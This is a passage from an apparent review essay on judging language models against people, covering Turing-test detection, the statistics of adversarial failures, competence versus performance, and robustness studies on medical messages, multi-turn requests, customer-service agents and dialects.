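The figures for people are the original judges' verdicts. Both models did far better, and the persona prompt made the task much harder for people and both models. GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on the probability a language model would assign to each word, was the best judge overall. It was right on 89.4% of pairs when it saw only the witnesses' messages, and the persona prompt made little difference to its accuracy. But it was right only 59% of the time when the machine was ELIZA, which Claude and GPT-5.5 recognised every time. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero detects language models more than it detects machines in general.

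Some language models are poor judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning correctly identified the human in 45% of pairs, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 40%, so both mistook the machine for the human in most pairs. More reasoning made almost no difference to Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy. Longer conversations did not reliably make the task easier, although few were very long.

The comparison with people has some limits. The human judges had to think of questions and chat in two windows under a time limit, while the models read finished transcripts without one. The best models were also newer than the machines they were judging, and may have seen text by those machines in training. Even so, the conversations clearly contained signs that most people missed. The machine did not write exactly as people do, and when judges in the original games did no better than chance, this was partly because they overlooked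 or misread the differences.

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (*Beyond pass or fail*, 2026) separated these two explanations more directly, using single written answers instead of conversations. People and models read short stories about deception, irony or misunderstanding and explained what a character was thinking. Then 3,824 human judges each saw one story with two answers, one by a person and one by a model, and had to pick out either the human's answer or the machine's. GPT-4 and GPT-5 judged answers from their own generation in the same way.

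The researchers first checked whether the human and model answers differed. A simple statistical model using 12 features, such as length, typos and punctuation, could tell human answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 93%. GPT-5 wrote more like a person than GPT-4 did, even without being told to imitate one, but its answers still had many differences that a judge could notice.

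The study measures the judges' skill as d′, which is 0 if they are guessing. With four judgements for each order of the two answers, the highest possible d′ is about 2.6.

| Judge and material | Pick the machine's answer | Pick the human's answer |
|---|---|---|
| People, on GPT-4's answers | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4, on its own generation's answers | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People, on GPT-5's answers | 0.77 | 0.27 |
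| GPT-5, on its own generation's answers | 2.09 | 2.01 |

GPT-4's negative score means that it usually picked the wrong answer when asked to find the human's. It associated long answers with whichever kind of writer it was asked to find, but the longer answers were usually its own. GPT-5 did not make this mistake and was far better than people at both tasks.

People became worse at the task partly because they still took long answers as a sign of a machine. Length had been a good clue for spotting GPT-4, but GPT-5's answers were about as long as people's. The best remaining clues were GPT-5's denser punctuation and its lack of typos, and most people made little use of them. People who often used chatbots did better when asked to find the machine's answer.

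None of this had anything to do with how well the writers understood the stories. Zhao and colleagues kept only answers that earned full marks, so that judges could not identify the human writers by their mistakes. In the first set, that left 295 of 400 human answers and 119 of GPT-4's 120. GPT-5 got all 120 of its answers right.

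## When failing an adversarial or Turing-style test is evidence of a gap

Suppose a pharmacy worker finds a misspelled refill request that all her colleagues can read but a language model gets wrong. She concludes that models are less robust than people. Many arguments about language models take this form. The conclusion may be true, but the failure supports it only if several unstated premises hold:

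- The request has one correct reading, and careful people agree on it.
- The model reliably understands the same request without the misspelling. If it doesn't, the failure shows poor accuracy or consistency, not poor robustness.
- The worker did not find the request by hunting for failures.
- People would do better under comparable conditions, and an equally long hunt would not have found requests that they misread.
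- Other current models resemble the one she tested.

### How much one failure shows

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much more probable it is under one hypothesis than under another. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(evidence | gap) / P(evidence | no gap)

The odds of a gap after the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. Suppose the staff misread 2% of misspelled requests, and the model misreads 2% if there is no gap and 10% if there is one. Suppose also that both read correctly spelled requests perfectly. If the worker picks one misspelled request at random and the model misreads it, the ratio is 0.10/0.02, or 5. Someone who began with even odds should now put the chance of a gap at 83%.

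If the worker tries 500 requests and reports only that the model misread at least one, her report is almost no evidence of a gap. A model with error rate p misreads at least one of 500 requests with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰, which is close to 1 at either error rate.

| What the worker reports | Probability if there is a gap | Probability if there is no gap | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
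| The model misread one random request | 10% | 2% | 5 |
| It misread at least one of 500 | almost 100% | 99.996% | 1.00004 |
| Its first error came on the 10th request | 3.9% | 1.7% | 2.3 |
| Its first error came on the 50th request | 0.06% | 0.74% | 0.08 |

The number of attempts is still informative. On average, the worker needs 10 requests to find an error if there is a gap and 50 if there isn't. When the first error comes on request n, the ratio is

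LR = 5 × (0.90 / 0.98)ⁿ⁻¹

which drops below 1 at the twentieth request. A first error on the 50th request is evidence against a gap, by about 13 to 1, even though the worker did find an error.

Counting every error in the 500 requests is better still. We would expect 50 errors if there is a gap and 10 if there isn't, and a count of about 25 would favour neither. Thirty errors would favour a gap by nearly 4,000 to 1, and 20 would favour no gap by nearly 6,000 to 1. These ratios are so extreme because the example allows only two error rates and treats the errors as independent. In practice the evidence would be weaker, but the count would still be far more informative than knowing only that errors exist.

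Nobody counts how many attempts lie behind the failures that people share on social media. If a million people each try once to make a model fail, and it fails once in 100,000 attempts, about ten of them will get a failure they can post.

### Tests made entirely of failures

A tester can also create the appearance of a gap by keeping only the requests that the model misread. Suppose the model and a pharmacist each misread 2% of the 500 requests, and their errors are unrelated. On a test made up of the model's errors, about ten requests, the model scores 0% and the pharmacist scores about 98% on average, although they are equally robust. A test made up of the requests that the pharmacist misread would reverse the scores.

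Bowman (2021) argues in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that absolute scores on adversarially collected tests are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". As long as a model makes any errors, someone can build a test on which it scores zero, and similar models will also do badly on that test. Someone could build such a test for a careful person too, because even careful people sometimes disagree with the majority answer, and the test could include only those questions.

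The records of how researchers built an adversarial test can be informative even when the scores aren't. In the first round of *Adversarial NLI*, BERT scored zero because the test set included only examples it had got wrong. But before that selection, 18% of the sentences workers wrote to fool BERT produced a confirmed error. That rate could be compared with the rate for another model or for people.

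*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) argues that adversarial filtering, or collecting items that models get wrong, is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark, for two main reasons. Filtering can remove whole kinds of language that the selecting model has already mastered, so the test no longer covers the task. It also rewards models for being different from the selecting model instead of better. If two models each fail on 5% of items and their errors are unrelated, then on a test built from one model's errors, that model will score 0% and the other about 95%.

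Filtering for hard items is tempting because it saves effort. Detecting an improvement from 80% to 81% takes a few thousand test items, but detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. Most of those items don't help compare good models, because every good model gets them right. A tester who filters can still estimate the overall error rate by recording how many items the search covered, provided they were a fair sample to begin with.

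Bowman also complains that researchers cite old failures as if they applied to current systems. The best system that Jia and Liang tested in 2017 scored 39 on the harsher version of their misleading-sentence test. By 2019 a newer model had scored 69, halving the error rate, yet papers still cited the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems". Bowman checked ten randomly chosen papers analysing language models from a 2021 conference, and none covered a model released after the summer of 2019. Comparing the newest models' successes with older models' published weaknesses would give readers a confused picture, and models now change much faster than they did then.

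Bowman considers understating what language models can do harmful, even when the motive is to discourage careless use. A company that can see a system working well has little reason to trust researchers who say it doesn't work, and may ignore their accurate warnings about bias or other harms.

### Performance and competence

Even a fair sample of failures does not show why the model failed. Linguists have distinguished competence from performance since Noam Chomsky's work in the 1960s. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the past tense of "swim" and has slipped, while an English speaker who cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin does not know the language. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that anyone comparing people with machines should make this distinction, as psychologists already do with infants and animals.

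Babies stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats in mid-air, which suggests that they expect things to fall and that they drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. A test that allows for a limitation can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak English, perhaps because their vocal tracts are unsuitable, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which suggests that anatomy was not the only obstacle.

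Firestone proposes three ways to make a comparison fair: give the machine human limitations, give people the machine's limitations, or adapt the task to each. The examples come from image recognition in the late 2010s, when adversarial images were the standard evidence of a deep difference between people and machines. In one famous case, researchers changed the pixels of a panda picture too slightly for people to notice, but a network then classified it as a gibbon.

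People were immune to these image changes partly because some were too small to appear on an ordinary screen. Firestone describes a 2018 experiment in which Elsayed and colleagues designed changes that would still fool several networks after the image had passed through a model of the human retina. To make these networks call a cat a dog, the changes had to add features that looked doglike to people as well. People who saw the picture only briefly also tended to call it a dog.

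In 2019 Zhou and Firestone had people label images under a constraint that machines face, choosing only from a fixed set of labels. The images were patterns that look meaningless to people but that networks confidently label as familiar objects. A person would describe one of them as grey and white bars on a swirling background, but the network, limited to its list, labels it "crossword puzzle". When people had to choose between that label and others such as "bagel" and "starfish", they picked the network's label more often than chance.

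The two experiments show that whether an image fools a machine but not people can depend heavily on how each saw it and was allowed to answer. They don't show that people are as easy to fool as the networks were. A brief glimpse is a severe handicap, and someone who picks "crossword puzzle" as the best of several bad labels does not believe the image is one. Firestone accepts that human limitations will not explain every case in which people resist an attack. People and language models also take in text differently, since people see letters and models receive tokens.

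One difference remained after Firestone's checks. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge whether two abstract shapes were the same, and all nine stayed at or near chance on a task that people find trivial. The limits of human eyesight could not explain this, because people did better than the networks, and neither could the labels, because people and networks had the same two options. The networks were also good at related tasks, such as judging whether two shapes touched. A failure that persists after such checks is much better evidence of a real difference, though this one concerns old image networks and does not bear directly on language models.

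### Human standards for machines

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models. They complain that researchers use it in only one direction, questioning whether a model that succeeds really has the ability but seldom asking whether something else got in the way when a model fails. They call this failure to consider other causes auxiliary oversight and describe three kinds of obstacle.

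A test can make demands beyond the ability it is meant to measure. Some models can solve letter puzzles, such as working out how "ABC" became "ABE" and making the same change to "MNO", but do worse when the puzzle uses a shuffled alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models do badly without a tool. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the alphabet in front of them.

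A model can also fail a test because its computation is limited. An experimental model called Huginn refines its answer internally over a variable number of steps. One test sentence describes someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few steps, the model favours "jars", so a tester who stopped it there would record a failure of common sense. With more steps, it switches to "glow sticks", the right answer.

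Interference inside the model can also cause failures. A small network can learn a general method for a type of arithmetic and still get problems wrong because answers it memorised earlier in training interfere with that method.

Their clearest case of an unfair comparison comes from the dispute about nested sentences, in which people received instructions and practice but the models did not. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model not trained to follow instructions may fail a test because it cannot produce the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show the ability the test was meant to measure.

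Comparisons between models and people often scrutinize human performance less closely. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability. A critic may demand near-perfect grammar from a model while dismissing people's errors as slips, but a fair comparison discounts slips for both or for neither.

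These objections are strongest against conclusions about understanding. They are weaker against conclusions about robustness, because robustness is a matter of performance. If a pharmacy runs a model with little reasoning to save money, and typos then cause errors that more reasoning would have prevented, its customers still get the wrong reply. The pharmacy's system is not robust, even if the model has the competence to answer correctly. The objections do count against a claimed robustness gap when the obstacle exists only in the test, or when the testers removed it for people but not for the model.

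### When failures under search are good evidence

A single failure disproves a claim that a system never fails, no matter how long it took to find. If a company advertised a model as able to read any misspelled drug name, it would have to withdraw the claim after one verified counterexample, even one that took a million attempts to find, but that counterexample would not show that a pharmacist reads misspelled names better than the model does.

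Adversarial tests are also appropriate when real users will be searching for failures. Suppose an attacker can fool a model once in a thousand attempts. Ordinary customers would rarely see a failure, but a program that sends a thousand varied messages has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A pharmacist might become suspicious after the third forged note, whereas a model that starts each conversation afresh has no memory of earlier attempts. The result of a long search is therefore the relevant measure for phishing and hidden instructions, but it shows a gap only when compared with human results.

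A failure is also stronger evidence of a gap when a theory predicted it. Someone who searches freely can always find a weakness and invent an explanation afterwards. A prediction specifies where the failure should appear, and it can turn out to be wrong.

The best-known predictions of this kind come from McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*. They reasoned that a system trained to predict text should be better at producing probable text than improbable text, even in tasks where probability ought to be irrelevant. For example, a coded message has one correct decoding, however strange. But if a model in effect weighs how well an answer fits the code against how likely that answer is as text, it will tend to produce ordinary sentences. They also predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones. They then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4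 on eleven tasks.

| GPT-4's task | What varied | Accuracy, likely or common | Accuracy, unlikely or rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | How common the version of Pig Latin is | 42% | 23% |
| Encode a message in a cipher | Probability of the original message | 21% | 11% |

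The errors often looked like fluent guesses. A cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet is over a hundred times more common online than one that moves each letter 12 places. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the 13-place version, but produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" from the 12-place version.

McCoy and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which models would make errors, so the low scores alone show little. The difference between the columns is better evidence because both columns come from the same kind of difficult task. Choosing hard tasks can lower both scores, but it does not explain why models score so much lower when the answer is improbable. The researchers also chose the tasks by considering how models are trained, not by searching through a particular model's errors.

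Another of their experiments comes closer to a robustness test. GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 46% of the time when the problem used digits, 39% when it used ordinary words, and 17% when it used words in alternating capitals ("tWo HuNdReD"). The numbers were the same each time, so the meaning didn't change.

McCoy and colleagues tested no people, so they say they cannot make strong claims about how people and models differ. They suspect that people share most of these tendencies to a lesser degree. People find improbable sentences harder to process, and they often read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" as if the daughter received the candle. A person decoding a message that ended with a bridge "of their owl" might well write "own", as the models did. The results are good evidence of a specific weakness in GPT-4 and a reason to expect a gap between models and people,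 but they don't measure that gap.

Reasoning models reduced the weakness but did not remove it. A follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested o1-preview. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. It did much better on rare tasks than earlier models had, scoring 99.9% on forming acronyms from the second letters of words and 100% with the usual first letters. But it used far more reasoning tokens on the second letters, and a gap between common and rare versions reappeared in some harder tasks, such as sorting words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order.

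*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes a similar difficulty in DeepSeek-R1. The model decoded a cipher correctly, but only after a long chain of reasoning in which it repeatedly doubted its answer because the text "does not make sense in English". It failed when asked to encode a message.

No published follow-up seems to have repeated these experiments on the frontier models of 2026. The cipher scores are probably out of date, since the best of these models now get nearly all of Kelly and colleagues' maths and symbol questions right. The theory may still explain some of the remaining errors, such as answering an altered riddle as if it were the familiar version.

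### Searching for human failures too

Comparisons between models and people are fairest when someone has tried equally hard to make both fail. Jia and Liang partly did this, since the harsher version of their test scored both people and models on the most damaging sentences. People lost far fewer points, which is good evidence of a gap between people and the models of that time. However, the sentences that lowered people's scores came from a set written to confuse machines.

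Linguists have spent decades collecting sentences that confuse people, including garden paths and comparative illusions. On many of these, GPT-5 did better than people who had to read quickly. So test items can make either models or people look worse, depending on whose mistakes the researchers set out to find.

Researchers can also search for a model's weaknesses more thoroughly than a person's. With access to the model's weights, they can calculate which small change to an input will most impair its performance, which nobody can do for a person. They can also query a model thousands of times without tiring it. Researchers can instead develop an attack on machines and then try it on people, as with the doglike cats, but this probably finds fewer human weaknesses than a direct search would.

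Bowman and Dahl suggest that adversarial testing would be better used in competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid failures for each system. A group of people could enter such a competition alongside the models. Writers would try to fool each entrant with small changes to requests it had already understood, and organisers would count the attempts. With the error rates from the pharmacy example, 100 attempts per entrant would usually be enough to tell the rates apart. If the organisers took six or more errors to indicate a 10% error rate, they would miss that rate about 6% of the time and wrongly report it about 2% of the time. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, so the writers could not adapt to what they learned about an entrant.

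Evidence from an adversarial test is strongest when the tester can meet these conditions:

| What the tester needs to establish | How to do it |
|---|---|
| The official answer is right | Have several people answer independently, without seeing the model's reply |
| The change caused the error | Run the original and altered versions several times each |
| The failure was not just the product of a long search | Report every attempt, including those the model got right |
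| People are harder to fool | Search for human errors with the same effort and the same kinds of change |
| The test did not handicap one side | Match instructions, practice, time and the form of the answer, and allow the model its usual reasoning |
| The weakness is not peculiar to one model | Fix the items, then test models that played no part in choosing them |

Few tests meet all of these conditions. Jia and Liang's comes fairly close, but the models it tested are now obsolete. Kelly and colleagues tested many models released after they had collected their questions, but they have no human scores on the variants.

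### Applying the criteria to Turing tests

A Turing test resembles an adversarial test because the judge looks for anything that will expose the machine, but a machine can be exposed without making an error. A model that replies "I'm an AI" when a judge asks about its childhood fails the test even though it understood the question. Judges can also identify a machine by its punctuation, or by answers that show more knowledge than a person would be likely to have.

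A robust model is about as likely to fail a Turing-style test as a fragile one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and failure is weak evidence of a gap in robustness. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, GPT-4o without a persona won about as often as ELIZA, even though it is much more robust than ELIZA, whose simple rules cannot handle most of what people might type. GPT-4.5's win rate doubled when it was given a persona, although its ability to understand typos and paraphrases did not change.

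Passing is also weak evidence of robustness. The winning persona mostly answers in fewer than five words and does not pretend to know much about the world, so it can reply "idk" to a difficult question and seem more human for it. The conversation is also short, so the witness has few chances to misread anything, and a misreading might pass for an ordinary human lapse.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, argue that a model may fail for superficial reasons but cannot pass by stylistic tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than a real person in the same game. This fairly answers the charge that any program could pass with the right slang. But it doesn't help much in assessing robustness, because the real person is also competing on style, which was the reason judges gave most often for their verdicts. Moore makes a related complaint about the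 Loebner Prize, a long-running Turing test contest, whose winners he describes as "smoke and mirror programs".

Better questions could make the games more informative. McCoy and colleagues propose a "limitation game", in which judges test for weaknesses they would expect from the way a model was trained. This would help judges identify machines, but a witness could still dodge the questions, and a person might be just as bad at a task such as decoding a cipher in a chat window.

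To measure robustness, a judge could ask both witnesses the same question in several wordings, some with typos, and score whether each reply answered it. Both witnesses would need instructions to be helpful and a reason to try. This would no longer be a Turing test in the usual sense, because a witness could get full marks even if it was obviously a machine.

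## Evidence from real tasks and real users

A language task is real to the extent that someone wrote the text for their own purposes, the answer leads to a practical decision, and a mistake harms someone. A refill request to a pharmacy meets all three conditions, since a patient who gets the wrong tablets may end up in hospital. A Turing test does not, because a judge who mistakes the model for the human loses nothing. Few experiments meet all three conditions. Researchers cannot risk giving bad advice to sick people, so they use old messages, invented cases or simulated customers. Most experiments also test only models, so they cannot show a gap in robustness between models and people.

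### Patients' messages

Some hospitals already use language models to draft replies to patients or to sort messages by urgency. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether the way a patient writes affects the advice a model gives. They used 61 questions from cancer patients, each with a GPT-4 summary of the patient's record, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They left out cases where the patient's sex matters medically.

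They then changed each text in nine ways meant to leave the medical facts unchanged. Software added typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or changed the capitalisation. A small model, Llama 3 8B, swapped or removed the patient's gender and made the tone more uncertain ("maybe", "sort of") or more colourful ("wow", "really"). Four models, including GPT-4, replied to every version. The researchers recorded whether each reply recommended that the patient manage at home, come in, or get a test or other resource.

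The researchers subtracted the variation between repeated replies to the original message. The table shows what remained for the question about managing at home, averaged over the four models.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Patient wrongly told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 points | 2.3 points |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 points | 5.1 points |
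| Typos | 7.0 points | 1.8 points |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 points | 3.1 points |
| All lower case | 6.0 points | 4.6 points |

Overall accuracy did not change, so average scores alone would not have revealed the problem. An average counts an unnecessary appointment and a missed emergency equally, although the missed emergency can do the patient more harm. After the researchers added extra spaces, the models also made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients.

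MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes the main result as a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to self-manage. In the paper, that figure counts changes both toward and away from self-management. Changes from seeking care to staying at home rose by 1 to 6.5 percentage points, depending on the alteration.

Some of the alterations may not preserve meaning. A patient who says they "maybe" have chest pain is describing something slightly different from one who says they have it, and a doctor could reasonably respond differently. Extra spaces and lower case are better tests because they are less likely to change the meaning, and they still changed the advice.

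In a second experiment, the same models diagnosed 1,333 cases, mostly taken from medical exams, either by reading a written description or by talking to a simulated patient. The alterations lowered accuracy by about 7 points. The average loss was nearly the same in conversations of several turns (7.6 points) as with the written description (7.5 points), although the researchers conclude that conversation makes the problem worse.

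Doctors supplied the answer key for the original messages but never saw the altered ones.

### The same altered cases for medical students

Some of the same researchers did test people in a follow-up, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025). They gave 800 texts, including altered versions of the same kinds of message, to four models and 36 medical students. Three students read each text and answered the same three questions as the models. The students earned $60 an hour, and none saw two versions of the same case.

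The researchers conclude that changes of gender and style affected the models more than the students. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because they used mutual information, which measures how much the answer to one version reveals about the answer to the other. It can be high only when the answers vary, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero even though it is perfectly stable. The models' answers varied little, as they almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended a test or referral.

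For example, suppose the students recommend staying at home for 50 of 100 original messages, and rewording changes 20 of their answers, ten in each direction. The mutual information between their answers to the original and reworded messages is 0.28 bits. If a model recommends staying at home for four of the 100 original messages and rewording changes four of its answers, two in each direction, its mutual information is 0.06 bits. The model scores much lower even though only a fifth as many of its answers changed.

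In another part of the experiment, GPT-4 turned written cases into doctor-patient dialogues or summaries of those dialogues. Here the researchers counted changed answers, and the result reversed. The students' answers changed about 20% more than the models', and they recommended managing at home over 30% more often after reading a summary.

That measure favours the models, since a model that says "no" to nearly everything rarely changes its answer. Different students read different versions and agreed with one another only moderately, so some of the change in their answers comes from differences between the students. And if GPT-4 left out a symptom, a different recommendation was reasonable. This is one of the few experiments on a medical task whose design can measure a gap between models and people, but its published measures do not show which group is more robust. The data are public, so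 other researchers could also calculate the flip rates for gender and style.

### Why another medical study looks more reassuring

Joshi and colleagues reported that models mostly handled typos and similar-sounding words well in three health-related tasks: judging the emotion in a tweet, sorting a medical abstract by disease, and answering a question about a medical note. In a breakdown of 72 of their results, typos and similar-sounding words never reduced a model's performance by more than half, while deleted words did so four times. Twelve of the 15 worst failures in the full study came from a GPT model, and the other three came from Llama.

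Joshi and colleagues found that average performance held steady, which is compatible with the results of *The Medium is the Message*. In that MIT experiment, average performance also held steady, even though the advice to individual patients changed.

Some of the improvements the researchers found reflect the answer key more than the models. One abstract described cancer of the gallbladder, and the official category was digestive disease. The model chose "neoplasm" (a tumour), which is also correct. When the researchers garbled words such as "carcinoma", the model switched to the official answer and its score went up. The researchers did not test people on these tasks.

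### Members of the public with a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) let people write their own text instead of altering someone else's, as all the researchers above did. The team gave each of 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student getting a sudden, severe headache at the cinema.

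Participants chose a course of action on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

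| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition and chose the right course of action about as often.

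Participants lost the benefit of the models' knowledge at two points. First, they often left out information the model needed. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opening messages were incomplete, and the participant later mentioned more symptoms in only seven of those. Second, participants struggled to pick out the good suggestions. The models named an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct. Participants kept an average of 1.3, of which 39% were correct, barely better than choosing at random from the model's suggestions.

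A message that omits a key symptom is a different request from one that includes it, so most of this is not a failure of robustness. In one pair of conversations that comes closer to such a failure, two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. We cannot tell from one pair whether the wording or chance caused the difference.

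The control group faced the same decisions as the other participants, but no human answered messages in place of the chatbot. A nurse answering the same messages might have asked about the missing symptoms, as doctors learn to do in interviews, or might also have struggled with participants who wrote too little. Adding a group that messaged a nurse would show how much of the loss is specific to models. The scenarios were also invented, so no participant was ill or frightened, and the models date from 2024.

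Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted their results. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions, while participants using those models scored below 20% in the study. When language models played the patients, they named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real participants. Their choices also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. In a University of Oxford statement (2026), senior author Adam Mahdi compares the testing such systems need to clinical trials of new medicines.

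### Requests that arrive in pieces

Real users often spread a request over several messages. A customer might write "I need a refill", then "the one for itching", then "I run out tomorrow". Laban, Hayashi and colleagues tested 15 models on requests like this in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026). They took around 100 instructions for each of six tasks, such as writing code, querying a database or solving a maths problem, and split each instruction into pieces. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

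Every model did worse on every task when it received the task in pieces over several messages, with an average relative drop of 39%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models of 2025, fell from 97% to 68% on code, from 97% to 44% on databases and from 90% to 64% on maths. When the models received all the pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording did not cause the drop. The scoring even favoured the longer conversations, because a model could try after each turn and was credited with its best attempt.

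The researchers ran each conversation ten times. They define aptitude as a model's 90th-percentile score across those runs, and unreliability as the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. Splitting the request lowered aptitude by 16% and more than doubled unreliability, so they attribute most of the decline to inconsistency rather than lost ability.

That division depends partly on the definitions. On a task marked right or wrong, two successes in ten runs are enough for an aptitude of 100%. A model that drops from ten successes to two would therefore show no loss of aptitude.

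Judging from the conversations, one possible cause is that models tended to offer a full answer before they had all the details, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on that answer when the missing details arrived. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest, and they wrote longer replies, which tend to contain more assumptions. Performance rose by only about 1% when the models were warned that details would come gradually.

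The experiment had no human assistants to compare with the models. People also guess early, as Madge and colleagues observed in Minecraft builders, but those builders fixed their mistakes afterwards, which the models often failed to do. This makes a gap between people and models plausible, but measuring it would require giving the same pieces, in the same order, to people who can write database queries.

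### Later models and changes of mind

According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team has since repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. The drop in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python code. Laban suspects that users who change their minds would cause larger drops.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, with such users. In one example, a customer asks the price of four bags, suggests two, and then either switches to two or goes back to four. The table shows average accuracy over 414 tasks.

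| What the user does | In one message | Over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| States the task | 91.7% | 55.4% |
| Also asks two clarifying questions | not tested | 51.0% |
| Proposes a change and accepts it | 85.1% | 49.9% |
| Proposes a change and rejects it | 84.2% | 47.4% |

The last row is the best test of robustness, because a rejected change leaves the task as it was. Rejected changes lowered the models' scores by about 8 points, both in one message and over several turns. The new errors often contained the rejected detail, as if it still applied. A pharmacy customer who wrote "make it 50 mg, no, leave it at 25" could therefore get the wrong strength.

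The much larger average fall, from 91.7% to 55.4%, varies by model and task and may overstate the models' weakness. Several models fell only slightly on code, where GPT-5.6 Luna went from 96% to 93%. On database tasks, five of the eight models ended up between 42% and 43%, although their results differ considerably elsewhere. The conversations may be partly responsible for this similarity, perhaps because some of them never supply a detail that the marking requires.

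*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) also found large drops across several model families when simulated users revealed, revised or redirected their requests. None of these papers appears to report how people did on the same conversations.

Training can remove much of the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to wait until it had the whole request, then answer as it would a single complete message. This raised its accuracy on split requests from 44.7% to 71.7%. The training used the model's own single-message behaviour as its guide to good answers, so the model already had much of the ability and mainly needed to learn to wait.

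### Customer-service agents

The benchmark τ-bench, released in 2024, is closer to a paid job. A model acts as a customer-service agent for an online shop or an airline, while a second model plays the customer. The agent must follow a written policy and can change orders and bookings. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks on average, and its pass^8 on the shop's tasks was below 25%. Those results are old, but they helped to establish repeated success as a measure of whether an agent is ready for customers. A 2025 successor, τ²-bench, adds tasks in which the customer must also act, such as by changing a phone setting. Models did worse when they had to guide the customer than when they could do every step themselves.

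Neither benchmark has scores for call-centre staff, who also apply policies unevenly.

The simulated customers are another weakness. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) scored how closely simulated users match real ones. Real people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while GPT-5 scored 72.4 and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2. More capable models were not always more realistic. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0, higher than Claude Opus 4. An agent that does well with a patient, articulate simulated customer may do worse with a real one who is annoyed and distracted.

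### Dialects, second languages and speech

People also differ in the kind of English they use. In *FLUKE*, rewriting a sentence in Singlish changed more of GPT-4o's results on pronouns than spelling errors did. Otmakhova and colleagues report that larger models were more robust only to surface changes such as misspellings, not to deeper changes like this one. How well a model could write in a given way also didn't predict how well it could read it, so a chatbot that can produce fluent Singlish may still misread a customer who uses it. Replacing names with ones from regions that are rare in training data also changed the models' results a great deal, but mostly because the names became easier to identify.

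*FLUKE* has no human scores for comparison. Such scores would depend on who took part, since a reader from Singapore would find the Singlish versions easier than a reader from Texas would.

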